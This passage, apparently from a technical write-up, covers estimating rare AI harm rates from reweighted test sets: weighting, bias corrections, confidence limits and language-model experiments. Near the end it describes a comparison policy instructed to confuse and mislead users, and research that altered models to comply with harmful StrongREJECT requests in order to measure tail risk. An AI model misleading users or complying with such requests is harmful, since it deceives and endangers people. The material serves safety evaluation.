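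Merging a small category with a larger one is another way to avoid large weights, but it can bias the estimate. Suppose that in Example B the analyst merges the dangerous type with a harmless category that makes up 9% of test prompts and 10% of live ones. The merged category has 10% of test prompts and 40% of live ones, so its weight is only 4. But the dangerous type makes up one in ten of its test prompts and three in four of its live ones, so the estimate converges to 0.04% instead of 0.3%. Merging causes little bias when the categories have similar harm rates or similar weights, and the analyst can check only the weights in advance.

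### Using a model of harm

A doubly robust estimate combines the test labels with predictions. Let g(x) be a model's prediction of the probability that prompt x leads to harm. The analyst averages the predictions over a large unlabelled sample of live prompts, then uses the labelled test set to correct them:

doubly robust estimate = (average of g over live prompts) + (average of w × (h − g) over test prompts)

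The doubly robust estimate is unbiased if the weights are exact, even if the model's predictions are poor, provided the model was trained on other data. It is also unbiased if the predictions are right, even if the weights are wrong. Prediction-powered inference follows the same idea, and its basic form uses a labelled sample from live traffic, so every weight is 1.

*Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (Iguchi and Kishimoto, 2026) tested a version of this on simulated rankings in which the outcomes were not rare, with 10,000 simulations for each setting. Both the weights and the predictions came from models fitted to the data. With 32,000 records, adding predictions cut the squared bias from 1.205 to 0.006 and the variance from 0.151 to 0.100. With 1,000 records, the squared bias fell from 0.99 to 0.10, but the variance rose slightly,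 from 2.28 to 2.37. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting errors in the weights.

Iguchi and Kishimoto also prove that predictions reduce the variance exactly when the weighted prediction error varies less than the weighted expected outcome. Randomness in the outcome itself doesn't affect this comparison, because it adds the same variance with or without predictions. For a rare harm, that randomness can account for nearly all of the variance. In Example B, a perfect model would give every dangerous prompt a 1% chance of harm, and adding its predictions to the plain estimate would reduce the variance by only 1%.

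The model's average prediction over live traffic is 0.3%, which is the true rate. The correction then subtracts 0.15 percentage points for each dangerous prompt in the test set and adds 15 points for each harmful item. With no harmful items, a test set with two dangerous prompts gives an estimate of 0%, and one with three gives −0.15%. A test set with two dangerous prompts and one harmful item gives 15%. The analyst would do better to report the uncorrected 0.3%, but can't tell from a test set this small that the model is right.

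An imperfect predictor can make the estimate much noisier. If it gives only yes-or-no answers, each false alarm adds an error as large as the prompt's weight. Suppose that in Example A it misses every harmful case and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary prompts. The variance of the correction is then about 500 times that of the plain estimate. When prompts have equal weight, a yes-or-no predictor helps only if more than half of its flags are correct, which is hard to achieve for an event with a rate of 0.02%.

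Using calibrated probabilities avoids most of this damage, as does multiplying the predictions by a tuned factor. The best factor is the covariance of w × h and w × g divided by the variance of w × g. But if the test set has no harmful items, the estimated covariance is zero, so the factor is zero and the estimate is zero again. Predictions help a rare-harm estimate when they identify the particular prompts that lead to harm, and an analyst needs a fair number of harmful examples to know whether they do.

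If the same prompt leads to harm on some runs and not on others, an easier option is to run each prompt many times. In Example B, if each response has an independent 1% chance of harm, running each prompt 100 times reduces the error from 1.93 to about 0.25 percentage points. The error does not fall if 1% of dangerous prompts always lead to harm and the rest never do.

### Choosing the prompts before the test

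All the corrections so far start with a finished test set. A developer who can still choose the prompts has much better options. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed sample among categories so as to minimise the variance of the post-stratified estimate. For a harm rate, the rule is

number of prompts in a category ∝ (live share) × √[harm rate × (1 − harm rate)]

In the version of Example A where ordinary prompts also lead to harm one time in 10,000, Neyman's rule assigns 124 of the 1,000 prompts to the sensitive category and 876 to the ordinary one, instead of 500 to each. This lowers the standard error from 150% of the true rate to 120%. No other split between these two categories gives a lower one, so a useful estimate needs more prompts or finer categories.

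The rule requires the harm rates that the test is supposed to measure, so developers have to guess them. A developer who wrongly guessed that ordinary prompts never led to harm would include none in the test and miss a third of the harm. Including a minimum number of prompts from every category protects against this.

A defensive mixture, which Hesterberg described in 1995, offers protection without any guess about harm rates. The developer draws a share α of the test set at random from live traffic and the rest from the usual source. The test distribution becomes αp + (1 − α)q, and the weight becomes

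w = p / [αp + (1 − α)q]

The weight can never exceed 1/α, because the denominator is at least αp. If a tenth of the prompts are live ones, no weight is above 10. Every live prompt also now has some chance of appearing, so coverage of traffic is complete. Mixing in live prompts can increase the average squared contribution of a harmful item to the plain estimate, but with exact weights it does so only by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α), which is an 11% increase when α is a tenth.

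In Example A, replacing 100 of the 1,000 prompts with live ones raises the standard error by about 5%. In Example B, replacing 20 of the 200 lowers the dangerous type's weight from 30 to 7.7 and roughly halves the error. It also reduces the chance that the test set contains no dangerous prompt from 13% to about 0.01%.

The table below compares removing the bias with changing the variance or the design. Every row uses 200 prompts from Example B and exact weights.

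| Method | Root-mean-square error (percentage points) | Test sets with no harmful item |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised estimate, unchanged | 1.93 | 98% |
| Bias removed with one live prompt | 2.01 | 98% |
| Weights capped at 10 | 0.86 | 98% |
| 20 live prompts mixed in | 1.1 | 92% |
| 100 prompts of each type | 0.30 | 37% |
| 180 dangerous prompts, 20 others | 0.22 | 16% |

Removing the bias doesn't improve the estimate here, and capping the weights reduces the error by underestimating the harm. Choosing 100 prompts of each type gives an estimate as accurate as one from about 10,000 prompts drawn from the original test distribution. Its error happens to equal that of always reporting zero, but it is right on average, and most test sets chosen this way contain a harmful item to examine.

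Coverage matters even more. If the original test distribution excluded the dangerous type, the estimates from self-normalising, the jackknife, BR-SNIS, capping and adaptive normalisation would all converge to zero. If a tenth of the prompts were drawn from live traffic, the dangerous type would have a weight of 10 and the estimate would converge to 0.3%.

Removing the bias is more worthwhile when a developer averages many small estimates. With 50 test sets like Example B, perhaps one for each language, the bias is a ninth of the random error instead of a sixtieth. One live prompt in each set would remove the bias.

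## Confidence limits for a reweighted rare rate

When a test set like Example B gives an estimate of zero, the true rate could still be high, so the report needs an upper limit. A 95% upper limit is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated test sets. The upper limits below are one-sided, while the intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

### When no response is harmful

Suppose a developer tests n prompts drawn at random from live traffic and finds no harmful response. If the harm rate is μ, the chance of this is (1 − μ)ⁿ. The developer can rule out every rate that makes this chance less than 5%, which leaves an upper limit of

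1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a thousand live prompts produce no harm, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. For a two-sided 95% interval, the 3 becomes 3.7. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* recommends the two-sided version for trials in which no patient relapses, and it replaces the number of patients with an effective sample size because some patients leave early.

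In a reweighted test set, the harm may be concentrated in the prompts with the largest weights, which the test set under-represents. Let w_max be the largest possible weight. A live harm rate of μ then implies that at least μ/w_max of the test distribution leads to harm. The chance of a clean test set is therefore at most (1 − μ/w_max)ⁿ, which gives

weighted upper limit ≈ 3 × w_max / n

This limit holds for any pattern of harm if the weights are exact, the test distribution covers live traffic and the draws are independent. If Example A had produced no harmful responses, the limit would be 3 × 1.98/1,000, or about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the Kish effective sample size of 510 gives almost the same number, because 99% of live traffic has the largest weight, 1.98.

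In Example B, the weighted formula gives a limit of 3 × 30/200 = 45%. An analyst who knows the category shares can get a tighter limit by finding the highest harm rate in each category that is compatible with its clean prompts. The dangerous type has two clean prompts, so its harm rate could be as high as 78%, at which the chance of two clean prompts is 0.22², or about 5%. That type makes up 30% of live traffic, so the overall limit is 23%. Using the Kish effective sample size of 21 gives a limit of only 13%.

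| Dangerous prompts, all clean | Limit from category shares | Limit from Kish size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 28.5% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 15.8% | 15.3% |

The Kish size is highest when the test set contains no dangerous prompts, so the Kish limit falls when it should rise. Suppose half of all dangerous prompts led to harm, making the true rate 15%. About 37% of test sets would still contain no harmful item, and almost all of those would give a Kish limit below 15%. The limit from category shares would be too low in only about 0.1% of test sets.

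The weighted formula requires the largest possible weight, not the largest weight in the sample. An analyst whose test set contained no dangerous prompts might mistakenly use 0.707 and report a limit of 1.1%.

### Normal intervals and the bootstrap

The most common confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For a reweighted rate, the usual standard error comes from a linear approximation to the ratio:

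(standard error)² = [sum of w²(h − r)²] / (sum of weights)²

where r is the self-normalised estimate. With no harmful items the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

The bootstrap fails in the same way. It repeatedly resamples the original test set with replacement and measures how much the estimate varies. If the original set has no harmful items, neither do the resampled sets, so every estimate is zero and the interval has zero width. In Example B, this happens for 98% of test sets, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 2% of the time.

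Both methods can also be unreliable when the test set contains only a few harmful items. A normal interval assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. Pournaderi proves that this holds in large samples if the weights have finite variance, but it may not hold in a small test set. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (2021) tested the normal interval and two kinds of bootstrap at settings close to those of an early Covid-19 antibody survey in California. In most cases, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 90% of the time.

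### Exact limits with an effective sample size

For a simple random sample, Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. Korn and Graubard adapted the interval to surveys in 1998 by replacing the sample size with an effective sample size, and the number of events with the effective sample size times the estimated rate. Neither replacement has to be a whole number.

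The result depends on which effective sample size the analyst uses. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) describes a version based on the weights of the observed events, much like the harm-specific size in the earlier section. This size is undefined when there are no events, so the method uses the raw n instead. In Example B, a test set of 200 with no events therefore has an upper limit of 1.5%, whatever the weights.

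Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, compared the normal interval with seven alternatives in simulated surveys that sampled people in clusters, such as households whose members resemble one another. When they computed the effective sample size from the sample with a simple formula, every interval contained the true rate less often than it should. They attribute most of the shortfall to error in the effective sample size, and got better results by estimating it from a model of the population. In a safety test set, several rewordings of one prompt form a similar cluster.

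Franco and colleagues set aside samples whose estimated variance was zero. This is reasonable for many surveys, but in Example B it would exclude 98% of test sets. Their recommendation of Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior therefore doesn't cover clean tests.

### Gamma limits for weighted counts

Health statisticians often weight death rates by age to compare populations with different age structures. Fay and Feuer proposed a confidence interval for these weighted rates in 1997. It treats the count in each age group as a Poisson variable, which is a good approximation when events are rare, and approximates the weighted sum with a gamma distribution.

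For a harm rate, let y be the plain weighted estimate, v the sum of w²h divided by n², and κ the largest weight divided by n. The two ends are

- lower limit: a low percentile of the gamma distribution with mean y and variance v
- upper limit: a high percentile of the gamma distribution with mean y + κ and variance v + κ²

Adding κ is equivalent to counting one extra harmful item with the largest weight in the test. If the test has no harmful items, the upper distribution is exponential with mean κ and its 95th percentile is 3 × w_max/n, so the gamma method gives the weighted rule of three.

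Bayer and colleagues tested it against the Korn–Graubard interval and a survey version of the standard Agresti–Coull interval. They simulated rates of 0.5% and 5%, with either 50 groups of 200 people or 8,000 people who each had their own weight. The standard deviation of the weights ranged from almost zero to nearly six times their mean. It is about equal to the mean in Example A and 2.9 times the mean in Example B. They generated 10,000 data sets for each of up to 500 sets of weights.

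Both competing intervals contained the true rate less often as the weights became more uneven. Their coverage fell below 60% in the worst cases, where a 0.5% rate was concentrated among the highest weights and the weights' standard deviation was more than four times their mean. The gamma interval's coverage stayed at or above 95% in every scenario, but the interval was often two or three times as wide as the others. In a real antibody survey of 1,281 Hispanic adults, adjusted for test errors, the upper limit was 11.75% with the Korn–Graubard method and 20.02% with the gamma method.

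*Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals for age-adjusted mortality* (Talih, Anderson and Parker, 2022) compared the Fay–Feuer interval with three narrower variants. The Tiwari variant adds an average weight instead of the largest, the Anderson–Rosenberg variant doesn't use the largest weight, and the Fay–Kim variant averages the two gamma distributions. The study simulated deaths in 3,147 US counties, 10,000 times for each county. Among Black residents, counting deaths from all causes, 207 counties had 10 to 19 deaths and noticeably uneven weights.

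| Method | Counties with at least 95% coverage |
|---|---|
| Fay–Feuer | 207 of 207 |
| Fay–Kim | 207 of 207 |
| Tiwari | 155 of 207 |
| Anderson–Rosenberg | 132 of 207 |

Nobody has proved that the Fay–Feuer interval always reaches its stated coverage. Fay and Feuer conjectured that it does, and Talih and colleagues note that simulations continue to support the conjecture.

Official statisticians sometimes use a minimum number of events instead. Morris, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of stability of directly standardized rates for sparse data*, simulated rates weighted across 19 age groups to find the smallest count at which a rate is worth publishing, and Talih and colleagues cite it in support of a threshold of about ten. A count of ten isn't a safe threshold for harm rates, because the extended version of Example A, in which ordinary prompts occasionally produce harm, typically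 yields ten harmful items and an estimate a third too low.

The examples are simple enough to calculate the coverage of nominal 95% intervals directly. In the last row, half of all dangerous prompts lead to harm.

| Test set | True rate | Normal | Korn–Graubard | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.02% | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| Extended Example A | 0.03% | 57% | 79% | over 99% |
| Example B | 0.3% | 2% | over 99% | 98% |
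| Example B, more harm | 15% | 62% | 63% | 98% |

For any set of 200 prompts with no harmful responses, the Korn–Graubard interval has an upper limit of 1.8%. It does well in the third row only because the true rate is below that limit. In the fourth row, the same limit is far too low.

### Thinning the test set

Another approach turns the test set into a random sample of live traffic by discarding prompts. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) does this to set error guarantees for a classifier's predictions, and the same steps work for a harm rate:

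1. For each test prompt, draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Keep the prompt if the number is at most w/w_max.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson limit from the kept prompts as if they were ordinary live ones.

If the weights are exact, the kept prompts are independent draws from live traffic, so the limit's guarantee holds at any sample size. But on average only 1/w_max of the prompts are kept. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) warns that this can leave a very small sample when the largest weight is high.

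In Example B, thinning leaves about seven of the 200 prompts. If seven remain and all are clean, the upper limit is 35%. In Example A, thinning keeps all 500 ordinary prompts and about five sensitive ones, and it has a 90% chance of discarding all ten harmful items. The result also depends on the random numbers, so thinning the set repeatedly and reporting the lowest limit is not valid.

### Bounds from concentration inequalities

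Concentration inequalities bound the probability that an average falls far from its expected value. They hold at any sample size, without a normal or gamma approximation. The most familiar ones, Hoeffding's and Bernstein's, require a known maximum for each term in the average, which here means a known maximum weight.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, adapt an empirical Bernstein inequality to weighted failures. They study control systems, such as a car that must brake to avoid the one ahead, and oversample the starting conditions most likely to cause a crash. With V for the sample variance of w × h, their 95% upper limit is

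plain weighted estimate + √(2V × 3.69 / n) + 8.6 × w_max / (n − 1)

The middle term depends on the data and is zero when there are no harmful items. The last term remains. It is 1.7% in Example A and 130% in Example B, nearly three times the limit from the weighted rule of three.

Dietrich and colleagues keep the largest weight small by using the defensive mixture described in the previous section. In their braking simulation, the gap between the weighted limit and the true failure rate shrank at close to 1/n, compared with about 1/√n for an ordinary binomial limit. They could compute the weights exactly because they chose both distributions. A developer who estimates the weights with a classifier can't rely on the same guarantee.

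Metelli and colleagues point out that a largest weight may not exist. If both distributions are normal and the target is wider, the weights grow without limit. They derive a bound from Cantelli's inequality that requires only finite variance. For a harm rate at 95% confidence, it adds

√(19 / Kish effective sample size)

to the plain weighted estimate, with the Kish size for the whole test distribution. This is 19 percentage points in Example A and 95 in Example B. Like the general bounds in the section on bias, it allows for the worst pattern of labels.

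Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a bound specifically for the self-normalised estimate. They use records of an old decision rule to predict how well a new one would perform. Their proof uses an Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds a function's variation in terms of how much the function changes when one of its inputs is redrawn. For each record, they calculate how far redrawing its weight could move the estimate, then combine these effects into a margin. A separate factor corrects for bias, and a final term covers the random choice of cases.

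Their theorem gives a lower limit on performance. They say an upper limit should be possible in principle but don't derive one. They also assume that each case has exactly one correct action, which has no counterpart in harm data. Even without these problems, the bound would be too wide for a rare harm, because its main margin is about 31 percentage points in Example A.

Kuzborskij and colleagues tested their lower limit and three competing ones on simulated data with 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655. All four limits were below the true value in all 100 repetitions. None was tight, but theirs was considerably closer to the true value than the others at error probabilities of 10% or less. The outcome was a correct classification, not a rare event.

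### Empirical likelihood and betting

Empirical likelihood assigns probabilities to the observed items so that the weights average 1. For each candidate harm rate, it finds the best-fitting assignment that gives that rate, and it rejects the rate if the fit is much worse than the best overall, using a cutoff from a large-sample approximation. In the simulation by Kuzborskij and colleagues, the lower limit was very close to the true value on average, but it varied so much that coverage fell below the stated level when the allowed error was small. The ordinary version also fails on a test set with no harmful items, because it assigns probability only to items in the set.

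Betting-based limits are valid at any sample size and at any moment during the test. For each candidate rate m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true rate is below m. After each test item, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (m − w × h)

where λ sets the size of the bet and is small enough that the factor can't be negative. If m is the true rate, the factor averages 1, so the gambler has no advantage. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The analyst can therefore rule out any rate for which it does.

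If no item is harmful and the gambler always makes the largest allowed bet, the upper limit is w_max × (1 − 0.05^(1/n)), or about 3 × w_max/n. Betting therefore gives the weighted rule of three, with a guarantee that holds even if a developer checks the results after every prompt and stops at any time. With an ordinary 95% limit, each check adds a chance of error, so stopping at the first favourable result lowers the true confidence below 95%.

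The largest bets are risky, because a single harmful item with the largest weight reduces the money to zero, leaving no useful upper limit. Smaller bets avoid this but give a higher limit when no such item appears. In Example A with ten harmful sensitive items, the largest bets give a limit of 0.61% and bets half that size give 1.2%. One additional harmful response to an ordinary prompt raises the second limit to about 1.5% and makes the first useless. The developer has to choose the betting rule before seeing the labels.

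When the weights are known only up to a constant, the gambler can instead bet on w × (m − h), which also averages zero when m is the true rate. This bet still requires a limit on how large the weights can be relative to one another.

### All the methods on Example A

With ten harmful sensitive items and exact weights, the methods give upper limits from 0.03% to 31%. The table also shows what the limits would be if all 1,000 responses had been harmless.

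| Method | Ten harmful items | None |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.031% | 0% |
| Korn–Graubard, size from harmful items | 0.034% | 0.30% |
| Clopper–Pearson, Kish size | 0.62% | 0.59% |
| Fay–Feuer gamma | 0.61% | 0.59% |
| Betting, largest bets | 0.61% | 0.59% |
| Thinning, usual result | 0.59% | 0.59% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Cantelli | 19% | 19% |
| Efron–Stein, main margin only | 31% | 31% |

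The limits range from 0.03% to 0.6% mostly because the methods make different assumptions about harm in ordinary prompts. Finding no harm in 500 ordinary prompts doesn't rule out a harm rate of 0.6% among such prompts, which make up nearly all live traffic. The first two methods treat the harm rate for ordinary prompts as zero because the sample contained no ordinary harm. If the analyst has good outside evidence that it is zero, 0.034% is a reasonable limit. Otherwise the limit is about 0.6%, thirty times the estimate.

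The Kish version gives a similar number for a different reason. It treats the test set as 510 live prompts with 0.1 harmful items among them. This happens to be about right in Example A because the ordinary prompts have both the largest weight and the largest share of live traffic. In Example B, the same calculation gives limits that are too low.

### Limits that allow for errors in the weights

Nearly all these methods treat the weights as exact. For instance, Bayer and colleagues studied only fixed weights and left estimated weights to future work.

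A bootstrap accounts for the uncertainty in fitted weights only if it refits them in each resample. Pournaderi proves that refitting reproduces the correct spread when the weight model has the right form, while holding the weights fixed does not. The bootstrap helps when the test set contains plenty of harmful items, but not when it contains none, because the estimate is then zero whatever the weights.

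Thinning extends more naturally to uncertain weights. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) takes an interval for each weight and uses the most cautious result that any weights in those intervals could give. For an upper limit on harm, this means deciding which items to keep as if harmful items had the highest weights in their intervals and harmless items had the lowest. Li and colleagues provide narrower regions for the weights, which would make the worst case less extreme.

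When the weights come from category shares, the analyst can set separate confidence limits on the shares and the harm rates, divide the allowed error between them, and combine them. Suppose that only sensitive prompts can lead to harm in Example A, and that the analyst estimates their share from 1,000 live prompts, 10 of which are sensitive. At 97.5% confidence for each limit, the share is at most 1.8% and the harm rate among sensitive prompts is at most 3.6%. Multiplying these limits gives an upper limit of 0.067% on the overall harm rate at 95% confidence, about twice the limit when the share is known exactly.

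Confidence limits also need to account for grader errors. Bayer and colleagues randomly draw values of the measured rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate to represent the uncertainty in each, apply the standard correction to each set of values, and take the limits from the results. In their simulations, intervals that ignored false positives almost never contained the true rate when false positives occurred. The corrected gamma intervals contained it at least 95% of the time in every scenario, but they were sometimes 12 percentage points wide when the false-positive rate was estimated from only 300 known negatives.

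### Choosing a method

Most of the choice depends on facts that the developer can establish before labelling any responses.

1. Find the largest possible weight. If there is none, or if it is too high to be useful, add live prompts to the test set to limit it.
2. Check for clusters. If several prompts are versions of one original, treat the originals as the sample, because none of the limits above counts rewordings correctly.
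3. Decide whether anyone will look at the results before the test ends and might stop early. If so, use a betting-based limit and fix the betting rule now.
4. If the completed test has no harmful items, compute a limit from the category shares. If there are no reliable categories, use 3 × w_max/n.
5. If there are harmful items, use the gamma limit, or betting for a proven guarantee. A Korn–Graubard limit is suitable only with good evidence that the prompts with larger weights are harmless.
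6. If the weights or the grader's error rates are estimates, give each of them part of the allowed error.

*Confidence intervals for weighted proportions* compares methods for stratified samples and finds that combining separate limits for each stratum gave the best coverage, which supports working category by category.

### The smallest rate a test set can rule out

A developer can calculate the best possible result before running the test, because a clean test gives the lowest upper limit. Without any assumption about where harm occurs, that limit is about 3 × w_max/n. With known category shares, it is approximately the largest value of

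3 × (category's live share) / (number of test prompts in the category)

For a category with only a few prompts, none of which produced harm, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on its contribution to the live harm rate is its live share × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)), where m is the number of prompts.

Hennhöfer and Preisach describe a similar floor in anomaly detection. The smallest p-value a new item can receive is its weight divided by the total weight, including its own. With the two dangerous prompts expected in Example B, a new dangerous prompt could not get a p-value below 30/230, or 13%, however unusual it was.

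The weights average 1, so the largest is at least 1. A reweighted test set with no observed harms therefore can't put a tighter upper limit on the harm rate than n random live prompts with no observed harms, unless the analyst assumes something about where harm occurs. Oversampling dangerous prompts lowers the limit only if the other prompts are known to be safe.

| Test set, all clean | Harm possible anywhere | Harm only from the sensitive or dangerous type |
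|---|---|---|
| Example A: 500 sensitive, 500 ordinary | 0.59% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 random live prompts, 10 of them sensitive | 0.30% | 0.26% |
| Example B: 2 dangerous, 198 others | 23% | 23% |
| Example B: 60 dangerous, 140 others | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Example B: 180 dangerous, 20 others | 9.7% | 0.5% |

In the previous section, the design with 180 dangerous prompts had the lowest error in Example B because only dangerous prompts lead to harm there. A developer who doesn't know this can't use that design to rule out a harm rate as high as 9.7%, because 20 clean results are weak evidence about the other 70% of live traffic. A test set that matches the live shares, with 60 dangerous prompts and 140 others, lowers the limit to 1.5%.

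The formula also gives the number of prompts needed to meet a target. To rule out a harm rate above 0.05% with the weights in Example A, a developer would need about 11,900 prompts with no harmful results, or 6,000 if the prompts came directly from live traffic. Any harmful results would raise the number needed.

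## Experiments with language models checked against direct counts

The simulations in earlier sections used invented labels. Several studies have instead run language models, computed a weighted estimate from the responses and compared it with a direct count. The researchers keep the prompts fixed and reweight responses from one model (the proposal) to estimate how another (the target) would behave.

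Three problems from earlier sections apply equally to reweighting prompts and reweighting responses, because they come from the arithmetic of weighting. A few large weights can dominate the estimate, the sample can miss the region where harm occurs, and most estimates can be too low while a few are far too high.

Weights can be much larger for long responses than for prompt categories. A response's weight is the product of one factor per token, a short piece of text that the model generates in one step. If each of 200 tokens is 10% more probable under the target than under the proposal, the weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. A prompt category that makes up 1% of the test distribution can't have a weight above 100. Weighting that fails badly on long responses may therefore not fail as badly on prompts weighted by category.

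### High effective sample size, chance-level rankings

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested response weighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. They compared five policies, each a model together with its standing instructions. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The others were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version instructed to confuse and mislead users.

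Every policy answered every prompt, and GPT-5 scored each response for quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treated the average GPT-5 score of a policy's own responses as its true value. GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model, also scored the responses, and the researchers calibrated its scores against a subset of the GPT-5 scores. The experiment therefore measured average quality, which is much easier to estimate than the rate of a rare harm.

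The weighted methods used only the base policy's responses to predict the other policies' scores. Landesberg and Narayan ran 13 estimators 1,250 times each, varying the number of prompts, the share with GPT-5 scores and the random seed. Here are four of the estimators.

| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised, raw weights | 38% | 0.160 |
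| Stabilised weights | 47% | 0.025 |
| Fresh responses, uncalibrated judge | 91% | 0.083 |
| Fresh responses, calibrated judge | 94% | 0.026 |

Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful policy, so a method that correctly ranked that policy as the worst and guessed on the other six pairs would get 70%.

With raw weights, the Kish effective sample size was below 1% of n for the three policies that really differed from the base. To stabilise the weights, the researchers replaced them with step functions that only rise or only fall with the judge's score, allowed a constant weight of 1 to be mixed in, and picked the mixture with the lowest variance. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95% of n, but the rankings stayed near chance, which the researchers had not expected.

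The stabilised estimates nevertheless had an error about as small as the best method's. Both results make sense if stabilising made the weights nearly equal. With exactly equal weights, every policy's estimate is the base policy's average score. That average is a good estimate for policies of similar quality, and the error figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

Landesberg and Narayan put the unhelpful policy's corrected value at about 0.48, which its stabilised weights could not have produced from any set of responses. Those weights had a Kish size of 84.6% of n, which means a standard deviation of 0.43 around an average of 1. Reweighting shifts an average by the covariance of the weights and the scores, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. Scores between 0 and 1 that average about 0.75, roughly the level of the other policies, have a standard deviation of at most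 0.43. The stabilised estimate therefore can't be lower than about 0.75 − 0.43 × 0.43, or 0.57.

Generating fresh responses from each policy avoids the need for weights. Adding weighted old responses through a doubly robust estimate didn't help. It put 94.1% of pairs in the right order, compared with 94.4% for fresh responses alone. But the calibration, derived from the base policy's responses, scored the unhelpful policy's responses 0.31 too high.

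### Testing the coverage explanation

Landesberg and Narayan blame much of the failure on coverage: the base policy rarely writes the kind of response that is typical of the target. They prove a bound for any chosen region of prompt–response pairs. If a share α of the target's responses falls in the region, and a share β of the proposal's, then

standard error ≥ σ × α/√(βn) × √(1 + χ²)

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any single prompt and response in the region. The last factor measures how uneven the region's weights are, since χ² is their variance after rescaling them to average 1. In the proof, outcome noise alone gives the weighted outcome a variance of at least σ² times the region's contribution to the average squared weight, and that contribution equals (α²/β) × (1 + χ²).

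The same argument works for prompts. In Example B, let the region be the dangerous type, so that α is 0.3 and β is 0.01. Each dangerous prompt leads to harm 1% of the time, so σ is about 0.1. The weights within the type are equal, so χ² is zero. The bound is 2.1 percentage points, the same as the actual error of the plain weighted estimate. But if the label is a fixed function of the prompt and response, as it is with a deterministic harm grader, σ is zero and the bound is useless.

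For each target, the researchers defined the region as the 90% of its responses with the highest average token probability, so α is 0.9. The table shows β, the share of the base policy's responses in that region, and the factor by which the mismatch inflates the standard error, according to their calculations.

| Target policy | Kish size, raw | Kish size, stabilised | β | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
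| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Different instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

Low coverage accounts for little of the inflation. For the last three policies, the coverage term α/√β is only between 1.3 and 2.1. If the reported factor is the product of the two terms in the bound, most of it comes from uneven weights within the region. The policy with the best coverage of the three also has the largest factor.

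The first row suggests another cause. Its two policies are identical, so every weight should be 1 and the Kish size should be 100% of n. It was 26%, so the token probabilities from the hosting service were evidently inexact. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate this problem from poor coverage.

In a simulation with exact weights, β fell from over 80% to under 1% for medium and large differences between the policies as the simulated responses grew from 25 to 400 tokens. The error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the error with fresh responses stayed near 0.01. Long responses can therefore make weighted estimates inaccurate even when the weights are exact.

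But the bound and the simulation both concern true weights, which differ from stabilised weights. The stabilised weights are nearly equal, which better explains the chance-level rankings. Any procedure that makes weights more equal, including capping the weights of a safety test set, automatically raises the Kish effective sample size, so the increase is not evidence that the estimate has improved.

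### Rare harmful responses to a single prompt

Weighting has worked much better when researchers designed the proposal distribution for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to respond harmfully to a given request, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and five open models with safety training.

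When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most predictable response, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A test that records one response per request will therefore miss most of the requests that can lead to harm.

For the proposal, the researchers altered the target model to comply with harmful requests more often. They could also blend this version with the target or switch back to the target partway through a response. Blending limits the weight of each token, much as adding live prompts limits the weights in a defensive mixture. The researchers used a preliminary sample on 10% of the requests to decide how strongly to alter the model. They then computed the plain weighted estimate from 1,000 responses per request and compared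 it with a direct count from 10,000.

Angell and colleagues report that the weighted estimates matched the direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They measured error as the average logarithm of the ratio of estimate to count. They also tested two models on 20 questions that invite flattery and 20 that invite made-up facts. Weighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and the gains were larger where the behaviour was rarer.

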